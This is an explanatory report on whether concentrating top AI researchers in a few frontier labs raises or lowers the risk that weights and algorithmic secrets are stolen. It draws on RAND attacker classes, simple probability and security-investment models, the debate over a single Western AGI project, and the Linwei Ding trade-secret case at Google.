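# Security Consequences of Clustering Top AI Researchers in a Few Organizations

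## What AI labs hold, who wants it, and the two opposing claims

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Only a few exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they employ many of the people who know how to build these models. Concentration here means that a few organizations employ a large share of the top AI researchers.

AI labs own things that other people would like to steal. Gathering the researchers into a few companies leaves fewer buildings to guard but puts more in each one, so it is not obvious whether theft becomes harder or easier. The answer depends partly on which of two quite different things a thief would want.

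### A file and an idea

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of a research center at RAND, a US policy research organization, explained why the file is worth so much. He cited estimates that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copied the GPT-4 file would have avoided the training cost and paid only to run the model.

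The thief would also escape the lab's safeguards. A lab can monitor customers who use its model through its own servers, but it can't see how a copy on someone else's machines is used, and whoever holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Newer models make old weights less valuable to a country or company trying to keep up. Nevo replied that this hardly matters if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has built a better one.

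The other thing worth stealing is an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method that makes training or running a model better or cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. The Romanian outlet TechRider relayed the remark from TechCrunch in *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. Amodei was asking the US government for help against spies at the time, and the figure is a round one. Better evidence that such methods are valuable comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a reduction of nearly two-thirds each year.

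Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers published the method openly, but a rival that had stolen it early would have been able to make every language model it trained from then on much more usable, even without stealing a working model.

A method is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. Methods also lose value, some within weeks, when another lab discovers them independently.

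Model weights and research methods need different defenses. A lab can keep a weight file on a small number of servers and forbid copies on laptops, and a very large file is awkward to smuggle out. A method is recorded in code, internal documents, chat messages and slides for management, and everyone who worked on it remembers it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that the attention mechanism, the central idea in modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

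For that reason, the RAND team centers its advice on compartmentalization, which gives each person access only to what their work requires. This makes research harder, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different parts of a lab. The experts disagreed about whether the most restrictive measures are worth it. They agreed more that recruiting, deceiving and pressuring people are greater threats than technical attacks, though this ranking is based on the judgment of only 20 experts rather than a count of thefts.

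Protecting a model's weights also helps protect a lab's know-how, because someone who obtains the weights may be able to work out some of the methods that produced them.

### Who would steal them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by what they can spend on a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopt these classes from an earlier RAND study of model weights. RAND's security levels, which rate how strong an attacker a lab can withstand, correspond to the same classes.

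| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1, with limited skill | several days | $1,000 |
| Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and industrial spies | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
| Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

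These attackers differ in what they want as well as in their budgets. Criminals want money, and could use a stolen model for fraud or sell it. A competitor probably has more use for methods than for weights, because selling a rival's model as its own risks discovery, while a stolen training method may leave no sign in the finished product. A competitor can also hire someone who knows the method. A hostile state may want both weights and methods, and can wait years to get them.

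Insiders are employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse access the organization gave them. RAND puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access. Insiders may act for themselves or for others. An engineer may copy files to start a company, to please a new employer, or because a foreign intelligence service has paid or threatened him.

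The labs describe the threat in much the same way. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 IPO filing that nation-states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders might try to reach its data, that applicants might seek jobs under false identities, and that outsiders might put pressure on employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of how often any of this happens.

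### How concentrated the researchers are

The most recent broad count comes from Zeki Data, a British data firm, and is reported in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. The count may be low, since not everyone has a public profile. It also cannot show what share of top researchers work at these companies, because it selects people by job type rather than talent and there is no worldwide total to compare it with.

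Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. Research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, the last two from much smaller bases. People who leave one big lab tend to join another. Of those who left DeepMind in the past twelve months, 60% went to three rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

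Some of the big labs' best-known researchers are leaving even as the labs grow quickly. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's long-time chief scientist, left with several senior colleagues to found a startup called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, had already left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Companies like these, founded by researchers who have left a larger one, are called spinout labs. Of the 29 researchers named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, 13 have left.

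Figures for total staff are easier to find but less useful. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). By September 30, 2026 it had about 5,300, according to the listing papers cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic's own research institute put the technical share at 56%, down from 61% a year earlier, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reported. That suggests about 3,000 technical staff, many of them software engineers rather than researchers. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Comparing such totals across companies is risky because they may not cover the same kinds of staff. Epoch AI, a research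 organization that keeps a database on AI companies, warns that its count for Google covers only the main AI division, while its count for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work elsewhere in the company.

Concentration in a few firms is also different from concentration in one place. A DeepMind researcher in London works for one of the dominant firms but lives thousands of miles from the San Francisco Bay Area, while a founder with five employees in San Francisco lives there but works outside those firms. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Mỹ* that Anthropic's staff work mainly in San Francisco. Zeki's regional figures cover continent-sized areas, so they are too broad to show how much of the profession lives around the Bay. They do show that a single firm's hold on a region can weaken quickly. DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires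 in the region covering Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained most from the decline.

Concentration in one firm and concentration in one place create different security risks. The more secrets a firm holds, the more a thief can get from one successful break-in. Geography affects which researchers share flats, gyms and parties, and how many targets one recruiter or violent person can reach without flying. Splitting a lab into five companies on the same street would change how much a thief could get from one break-in, but not these geographic risks.

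### The two claims

One claim is that concentration improves security because it gives thieves fewer targets. If ten companies hold the same method, a thief can go after the worst guarded, but if only two hold it, the thief has to get past one of those two. Many security measures, such as a vetting office, overnight network monitoring and a building that resists eavesdropping, also cost about the same whether a company has fifty researchers or five thousand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a lab at the top of RAND's security scale would need isolated, specially built facilities and staff with security clearances, perhaps with government help and years of preparation. A thirty-person startup cannot afford that, but Anthropic, which held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026, could at least try. Governments can also work closely with five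 companies much more easily than with fifty. And the founders of every spinout lab take what they remember to a new office, probably with weaker defenses.

Pay may also discourage employees from selling their employer's secrets, since those who own valuable stock in the company have a lot to lose. Tiền Phong, citing a firm that tracks private shareholdings, reports that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, 96% of the total, held stock worth more than $1 million once the company had priced its shares.

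People who think concentration is dangerous reply that thieves try harder when the target is more valuable. A lab that holds the best model and many of the best methods is worth a billion-dollar operation, and no private budget reliably stops an operation of that size. Even RAND's highest security level describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such attempts. A bigger lab also tends to put more people near each secret. Nevo doubted that any lab's chief executive has even 50 employees who could be trusted with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Growth makes this worse. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its present staff arrived in under two years. A source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than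 the mission.

Individual researchers are also easy to identify, because the profession is small and its members sign papers, speak at conferences and make the news when they change jobs. The data firm Zeki compiled its list of 20,900 people from public information, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same. Wealth may make some researchers harder to bribe, but it does not make them or their families harder to threaten.

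Neither case fully refutes the other. A large lab doesn't necessarily give many people access to its secrets. A lab of five thousand can confine a method to twenty people, while everyone in a startup of thirty may know everything. Merging labs gives a thief fewer places to steal a secret from only if the labs held the same secrets. If ten companies each have their own, merging them just puts all ten secrets in one place. The two sides disagree mostly about whether defenses improve faster than the value of what could be stolen grows, and the answer could easily differ between a file on a guarded server and an idea that several hundred people know.

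The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, all with limits. Numerical models can show what follows from assumptions about thieves and guards, but not whether the assumptions are true. Criminal cases give the most detail about how insiders work, but only about those whom investigators caught and prosecutors chose to charge. Lawsuits between companies show what employers fear, but the allegations often never reach a verdict. The chip industry has a much longer history of espionage than AI does, but chipmaking depends on factories and equipment in ways that AI research does not. Statistics on insiders cover many more people, but few of them are AI researchers, and the data omit thefts that nobody noticed. Tests of screening and monitoring can measure error rates, though usually under easier conditions than in a real office. Records of state recruitment show how many people a government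 approached or enrolled, not how many stole anything. North Korean hiring fraud shows that impostors can get hired, though mostly at companies with less to protect. Breach data allow a comparison of large and small firms, but large firms may detect and report more breaches. The labs' own security documents show what they promise but are poor evidence of what they do. Police and court records document actual threats and violence, but too few to support a trend.

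## What simple models say about fewer, larger labs

Nobody knows how often thieves succeed against frontier labs, so the percentages and dollar amounts in these examples are made up for illustration, and only the comparisons between them matter.

### Counting labs

Suppose five labs hold the same secret, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five labs keep the secret is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one loses it. The secret would be much safer in a single lab with the same 5% risk. Even if merging the labs quadrupled that risk to 20%, the secret would still be slightly safer than in five labs.

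The 23% estimate is too high if the labs share weaknesses. Five labs that rent servers from the same cloud company might all lose the secret through one flaw in its software. In the extreme case, where a thief gets into either all the labs or none of them, the yearly chance of theft is 5% however many labs there are.

Differences in security between labs can matter more than the number of labs. If two large labs each have a 3% chance of losing the same secret, the chance that it gets out is 5.9%. If a few of their researchers then start a spinout lab that holds the secret and has a 15% chance of losing it, the total rises to 20%. Even if the two large labs then made theft from themselves impossible, the chance would still be 15%.

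### Counting attempts

This way of counting assumes that if five labs become one, the surviving lab's risk stays at 5%. That is odd, because it implies that thieves who would have attacked the other four give up instead of attacking the remaining one.

If several labs merge into one, thieves will probably redirect their attempts to it. Suppose they make 20 attempts a year across the industry, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, whether they try each of five labs four times or one lab twenty times. With the number of attempts fixed, merging helps only if it makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

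| Situation | Attempts | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab or five, same defenses | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| One lab with better defenses | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Better defenses, twice the attempts | 40 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Better defenses, plus one top-priority state operation | 20 + 1 | 0.5%; 10% for the state operation | 19% |

When success rates are this low, the chance of a theft depends almost entirely on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Concentration therefore reduces theft if it cuts the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the number of attempts.

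The table includes a state operation because attempts differ in quality. If a merged lab halves the success rate of ordinary thieves but attracts a single operation by RAND's highest class of attacker, with a 10% chance of working, the added risk cancels the entire gain.

Thieves can also choose their targets. Suppose the success rates per attempt at five labs are 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, which average 1%. Twenty attempts spread evenly across the labs still give an 18% chance of at least one theft, but twenty attempts on the weakest lab give 30%. If all the researchers moved to the best-defended lab and thieves made the same twenty attempts there, the chance would fall to 4%. The risk after consolidation therefore depends heavily on which lab absorbs the others.

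### Counting insiders

Better defenses against outsiders do little to stop insiders. Real rates of insider theft are hard to establish, but suppose 2,000 people work at the leading labs and each has a 0.05% chance of stealing something in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, whether they all work for one company or for five companies of 400.

Merging labs can give each dishonest employee access to more information. In a company of 400, he can take at most what that company holds. If five such companies merge into one of 2,000 with open internal files, he can take up to five times as much, provided the five held different information. The merged lab can undo this by walling off its five research programs from one another, so that each employee can reach about as much as he could in a separate lab.

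One advantage of concentration is that fewer labs hold the same secrets. Suppose a lab needs 50 people who know the details of a training method to use it. If only one lab has the method, 50 people know it, and the yearly chance that at least one of them steals it is 2.5%. If five labs have discovered the same method, 250 people know it and the chance is 12%. If all of one lab's 2,000 employees can read about it on an internal website, the chance is 63%. On these numbers, limiting access to those who need it reduces the risk more than going from five labs to one, though the two measures work well together.

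The weak point in this calculation is the fixed 0.05%, which treats stealing as a trait that a small share of people have wherever they work. A foreign intelligence service that decides one company matters more than all others will approach that company's staff more often, which will raise the rate there. But larger companies may vet new staff more carefully, which would lower it.

### What the thief gets

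A theft from one of five labs may do much less damage than a theft from the only lab, depending on how much the labs' secrets overlap. Suppose the industry's secrets are worth 10 units in all, and a thief gains nothing extra from stealing the same secret twice. The table compares five labs, each with a 5% yearly chance of losing everything it holds, with one lab that holds all 10 units.

| What the five labs hold | Expected yearly loss, five labs | Expected yearly loss, one lab at 5% | Risk at which one lab does no better than five |
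|---|---|---|---|
| All hold the same 10 units | 2.3 | 0.5 | 23% |
| All hold the same 5 units, plus 1 unit each of their own | 1.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Each holds 2 units that nobody else has | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

If five labs all hold the same secrets, merging them can reduce expected losses from theft even when the merged lab is more than four times as likely to be breached as each original lab was. If each lab holds different secrets, the merger increases expected losses whenever it raises the risk of a breach at all.

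One lab and five labs can also have the same expected loss but different chances of losing everything. If five labs hold different secrets, and each has an independent 5% chance of theft per year, the chance of losing all the secrets in one year is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. With a single lab, it is 5%. A country that could live with losing one lab's methods but not all of them should prefer five labs.

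The overlap probably differs between weights and methods. Leading labs train models with similar abilities, so a criminal who wants a capable model to misuse can take whichever is easiest to steal. The top row is the better guide to that case. A state that wants to build the best model itself has little use for the second best, so it will target the leader however many other labs there are. Methods lie somewhere in between, because labs keep rediscovering one another's ideas.

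### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer studied how much people contribute to something they all share when the result depends on the smallest or largest contribution instead of the sum. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security, using a city's defenses as an example. If several people build one wall and its strength depends on their combined work, the case is called total effort. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, it is called weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, it is called best shot.

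When several labs hold the same secret, protecting it is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy. Varian showed that when each defender chooses its own level of effort, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the security of the whole. The others gain nothing by exceeding that defender's effort. A lab that believes a careless rival has the same training method therefore has little reason to spend much on protecting its own copy.

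Varian also found that when defenders' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more defenders join, because a larger group is likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive. If all the defenders are identical, their number makes no difference. In the 23% calculation, identical labs were worse than one because the thief had a separate chance at each lab, whereas in Varian's model labs that make equal efforts are either all breached or all safe. Real labs are neither identical nor perfectly correlated, so both effects probably operate.

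He suggested a legal rule that sets a standard of care and punishes only defenders who fall below it. In a weakest-link system, this can produce the right effort because each defender knows the others have reason to meet the standard. Making a careless defender pay for every failure doesn't generally do so. Applied to AI, his argument supports one security standard for all labs that hold similar secrets, which wouldn't require a merger.

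Some parts of security are best-shot problems, in which everyone's protection depends on the best single effort. If one lab discovers how a spy group gets in and tells the others, they all benefit, so each would like another lab to do the investigating. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments with people and found that free riding, or leaving the work to others, was least common in weakest-link settings and most common in best-shot ones. A group of labs might therefore do reasonably well at matching one another's defenses but badly at sharing what they learn about attackers, while a single large lab has no other lab to leave that work to.

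### How much a lab will spend

Whether a bigger lab is harder to rob depends on what it chooses to spend. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has information whose theft would cost it an amount L, after allowing for the chance that anyone attacks. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability falls to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm's net gain is

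(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. The more its information is worth, the more it should spend. For two broad families of breach-probability functions S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than about 37% of v × L, the expected loss without new security.

The same formulas apply when labs merge. Suppose five labs each have $1 billion at stake and face one attack a year, which has a 40% chance of success without extra security spending. Suppose also that the first $10 million of that spending halves the probability and the next $10 million brings it to a third of its starting value, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas. Each lab's best choice is to spend about $53 million, which cuts its risk to 6.3%. A merged lab with $5 billion at stake should spend about $131 million,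 about half the five labs' combined spending, and its risk falls to 2.8%.

If all five attackers targeted the merged lab, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 13%, compared with 28% for the five separate labs. Attackers would have to make about eleven attempts instead of five to cancel the benefit of merging.

How strongly this result supports concentration depends on the function chosen for S. A fivefold increase in the stakes cuts the risk per attack by a factor of 2.2 in this example, and by a factor of five in Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, saw no reason to think that any function in either family describes a real organization. He also built cases that meet the original conditions and justify spending up to half the expected loss, or nearly all of it if one condition is relaxed. *Investing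 in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% ceiling to many more functions. That ceiling matters less here than how quickly extra spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured at an AI lab.

The best economic argument for larger labs is that some protections, such as an isolated building with its own power and vetted staff, do nothing until they are complete. Gordon and Loeb assume instead that even a little spending always does some good. If each lab in the example first had to pay $500 million for such a building before any other spending had an effect, none of the five would find it worthwhile, but the merged lab would still gain more than a billion dollars by paying.

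The model gives less reason for optimism about protecting methods. In one of Gordon and Loeb's families of breach-probability functions, S, the best amount to spend protecting very vulnerable information is zero. Their example is a company quietly trying to sell one of its divisions. Once enough bankers, employees and contacts know, the company can't buy even mild secrecy at a reasonable price. An algorithmic secret that several hundred people know may be similar. If so, a lab could rationally spend heavily on guarding its weights and almost nothing on guarding its ideas.

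Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own loss, and they say the model doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses. Suppose the theft of one lab's secrets would cost the lab $1 billion and its country $10 billion. With the same numbers as before, the lab spends $53 million and accepts a 6.3% risk, but it would be best for the country if the lab spent $190 million and reduced the risk to 2%. Merging labs narrows this gap because the merged lab has more of its own money at stake, but doesn't close it because no company bears the military cost of a theft.

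### Thieves who respond

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes a fixed chance of attack. A firm can strengthen its defenses, but it doesn't attract more thieves by becoming a better target. The model therefore leaves out the effect that critics of concentration worry about.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of this assumption. In the model, attacks come in bursts because each one temporarily raises the chance of another, as happens when many hackers rush to use a newly found flaw. In one simulation, each attack sets off 0.6 further attacks on average, and those set off others, so a background rate of 27 attacks grows to a long-run average of 67.5. A defender who raises spending during a burst does better than one who fixes a budget in advance, and a lab with a standing security team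 can do that more easily than a startup. But the bursts in the model depend only on earlier attacks, so a lab with ten times as much to steal does not attract more of them.

At the end of his paper, Varian lets the attacker react to the prize. The chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side compares the cost of effort with the value of winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender must make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

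Suppose a unit of effort costs a lab 1 and a thief 2, and the lab's secrets are worth 100 to each of them. The lab's ratio of cost to value is 0.01 and the thief's is 0.02, so the thief gives up. If five such labs merge and the combined secrets are worth 500 to each side, both ratios fall by the same proportion and the thief still gives up. The result reverses only if the value of the secrets grows more for the thief than for the lab. If a government values the merged lab's secrets at 2,000 because they have military uses, the government's ratio drops to 0.001, below the lab's 0.002, and the lab faces constant attack. On this reasoning, concentration is dangerous when it makes commercially valuable secrets strategically valuable.

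This simple model assumes that attackers either all give up or all persist. Real attackers vary, but the distinction is still useful. A criminal group that wants to sell a stolen AI model has limited use for it, so better defenses at one lab may lead the group to choose another target. A state that believes AI will decide its military position may persist at almost any expense.

### The case for a government project

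Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for locking down the labs in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years. He thought stolen weights would matter most once AI systems could do AI research themselves, since a rival who copied such a system could put it to work at once and erase the American lead. He thought methods mattered already, and estimated that having the secrets American labs would develop on the way to AGI could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

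He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, while only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. Limiting access to those who need it would be like going from 2,000 people to 250 in the insider calculation, which lowers the chance of theft from 63% to 12%. That part of his case holds up well, and it depends very little on the number of labs. He also pointed out that trading firms such as Jane Street keep valuable secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

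He also described security as a commons problem. A measure that slows research by 10% hurts a lab that competes with others, even if the country would accept the delay to protect its lead. This matches the gap between private and national losses in the Gordon-Loeb example. Varian's weakest-link problem makes it worse, because the careful lab slows down and a careless rival may still leak the same idea. A standard that binds every lab would address both problems.

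Aschenbrenner went further and argued that only the government could stop a determined state. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even after a crash security effort by private companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's judgment, reported secondhand. If it is right, government protection would cut the risk at least fivefold, more than the 2.2-fold gain from merging five labs in the spending example.

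This argument gives weaker support for a single project. Government protection does not require merging the labs, since a government that can vet one company's staff can vet another's. The government's own security record is also mixed. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, a clear example of the danger of keeping everything valuable in one place.

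He predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has also passed, and nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services can check whether the leaks happened.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also starts from the premise that companies can't resist states alone, but draws a different conclusion. It proposes that intelligence agencies share what they know about spying on AI developers, that security agencies publish detailed guidance, and that the labs set up a center to share information about threats. These measures fit the best-shot parts of security. The government finds a spy group once and warns everyone, so a small lab gets some protection it could never pay for, and size gives less of an advantage. The proposal does much less about weakest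 links, because its guidance is voluntary and careless labs are the most likely to ignore it.

### One project or several

The closest analysis of whether merging would help is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought. It considers an extreme case, in which the US government merges all western AGI projects or closes all but the leader, and reaches no firm answer on security. Forethought noted that a single project would have fewer places to defend but would be a more tempting target. It would probably get the government's best protection, but might face serious attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some kinds of attack surface, such as the number of people and buildings, also grow with total size, so a very large project could have more attack surface than several smaller ones.

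A reader of a forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project* objected that the comparison should hold total resources fixed, in which case one merged lab has fewer pieces of software to check than three labs do. A defender of the essay replied with an example in which the government, wanting to beat China, replaces three labs of 100 people each with a national project of 1,000. At the 0.05% rate used above, the chance of an insider theft rises from 14% to 39%. That increase comes entirely from hiring, so the reply is convincing only if a merger would come with more staff.

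Another reader offered an example with made-up numbers. A thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If there are three, he has to divide his efforts, so his chance against each falls to 33%, and his chance of robbing at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. This result depends on the 33%. If his chance against each fell to about 21%, he would be as likely to rob at least one of the three as to rob the single project, and if it fell further, he would be less likely to. The 33% assumes that a thief who spends a third of the effort on each project keeps much more than a third of his effectiveness. That is plausible for phishing emails, where the first few take little effort, but much less plausible for planting an agent inside a company for years.

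The same thread contains the weakest-link objection, that several projects are only as safe as the worst of them. A defender of the essay replied that every project only has to be secure enough, and expected that the US government could provide two to five projects with security level 4, and perhaps level 5. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states. If that is right, even the worst lab would be secure enough. Forethought admitted in the essay that its authors were not security experts.

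A participant who favored having more than one project later wrote that two were probably better overall than either one or six. That view reflected concerns beyond theft, especially the power a single project would hold, but the simple count of labs gives it some support on theft as well. If each lab has a 5% chance of a theft, going from six labs to two lowers the chance of at least one theft from 26% to 10%. Going from two to one lowers it only to 5%, and is the step most likely to persuade a foreign government that the project is strategic.

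The debate was sharper over whether merging the labs would give attackers more motive to steal. One reader argued that a model with given abilities is equally tempting whoever built it, so a single project with better defenses must be safer at any given level of ability. The reply was that China would conclude from a government decision to merge the labs that AGI mattered more than anything else, and would try much harder to steal it. Today's concentration sends a weaker signal because it came about through hiring and investment, not government decree. If the reply is right, it is a much stronger objection to a national project than to a few large companies.

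Forethought also suggested that a single project would do more to stop the spread of dangerous models than to stop China, and the attempts model supports this. Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and can't easily make more. If a merger cuts the chance per attempt to 0.2%, their chance of at least one theft a year falls from 18% to 4%. Now suppose China runs one operation a year with a 10% chance of success. If the merger halves that chance but China runs three operations instead of one, its chance of at least one theft rises to 14%.

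Some readers wanted a project that included China, so that China would have no reason to steal. One replied that members would take what they learned back to secret projects of their own. Such a project could also leak through its staff. If 500 people work there and governments press them hard enough that each has a 1% yearly chance of passing something on, the chance of at least one leak within the year is more than 99%. Forethought returned to the subject in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which considers development by a group of governments. The series says most of its papers belong to a line of research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue further.

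## Criminal cases against employees of AI companies

The calculations so far use made-up rates of insider theft. Court papers describe very few real cases, but US prosecutors have brought two against engineers at leading AI companies in enough detail to follow step by step. Linwei Ding copied files about Google's data centers, and a jury convicted him, though the judge later threw out half the counts. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

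### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He became a permanent resident in 2021. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains its large AI models.

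Google employee Linwei Ding copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, according to the first indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Within weeks of the first upload, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company in China. He visited the company late that year and was joining its investor meetings by about December. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company.

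The files described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets chips exchange data, the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine, and a custom network card. The list included no model weights, so a rival couldn't have used the files to run a Google model, but it would have had a head start on building the machine that trains one.

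The trade secrets in Ding's case are closer to algorithmic secrets than to model weights, though they are harder to use than a few valuable lines of code. Plans for coordinating thousands of chips are of little use to someone without the chips, and Ding was still looking for investors. In a document he circulated in November 2023, his company, Zhisuan, claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and promised that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" to suit China.

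Estimates of how much he took vary widely. Prosecutors counted more than 500 confidential files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second, and they presented more than 2,000 pages at trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026), drawing on Reuters, put the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 held trade secrets. These are counts of different things, but if Infobae's figures are right, less than 1% of the pages he took held trade secrets, so the number of files an insider copies is a poor guide to the damage.

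Prosecutors said that Ding also hid his absences from the office by having an intern scan his Google badge several times while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about 22 months after the first upload. Google's monitoring did not stop the copying, which lasted more than eleven months.

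### Why the espionage counts failed

US law has two crimes for stealing trade secrets. Trade-secret theft means taking confidential business information for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the theft will harm the owner. It carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and it carries up to 15 years per count. One copied file can support both charges, which differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the thief's state of mind.

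Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted him of all 14. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to Infobae.

At trial the defense argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them. The jury wasn't persuaded, but broad access is still a problem for any big lab, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that lets thousands of people read its methods weakens its position in court as well as its security.

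On August 20, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but left his seven convictions for trade-secret theft in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria accepted that Ding had stolen the secrets, but wrote that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

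The law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, not just a Chinese company, so the dates probably matter a good deal. Two of the clearest signs of an interest in the Chinese state come from late 2023: the Zhisuan document about China's needs, and Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program, a government scheme that rewards experts for bringing their work to the country. The copying in the charges had ended about half a year earlier. While it was going on, Ding was negotiating with one private company and founding another.

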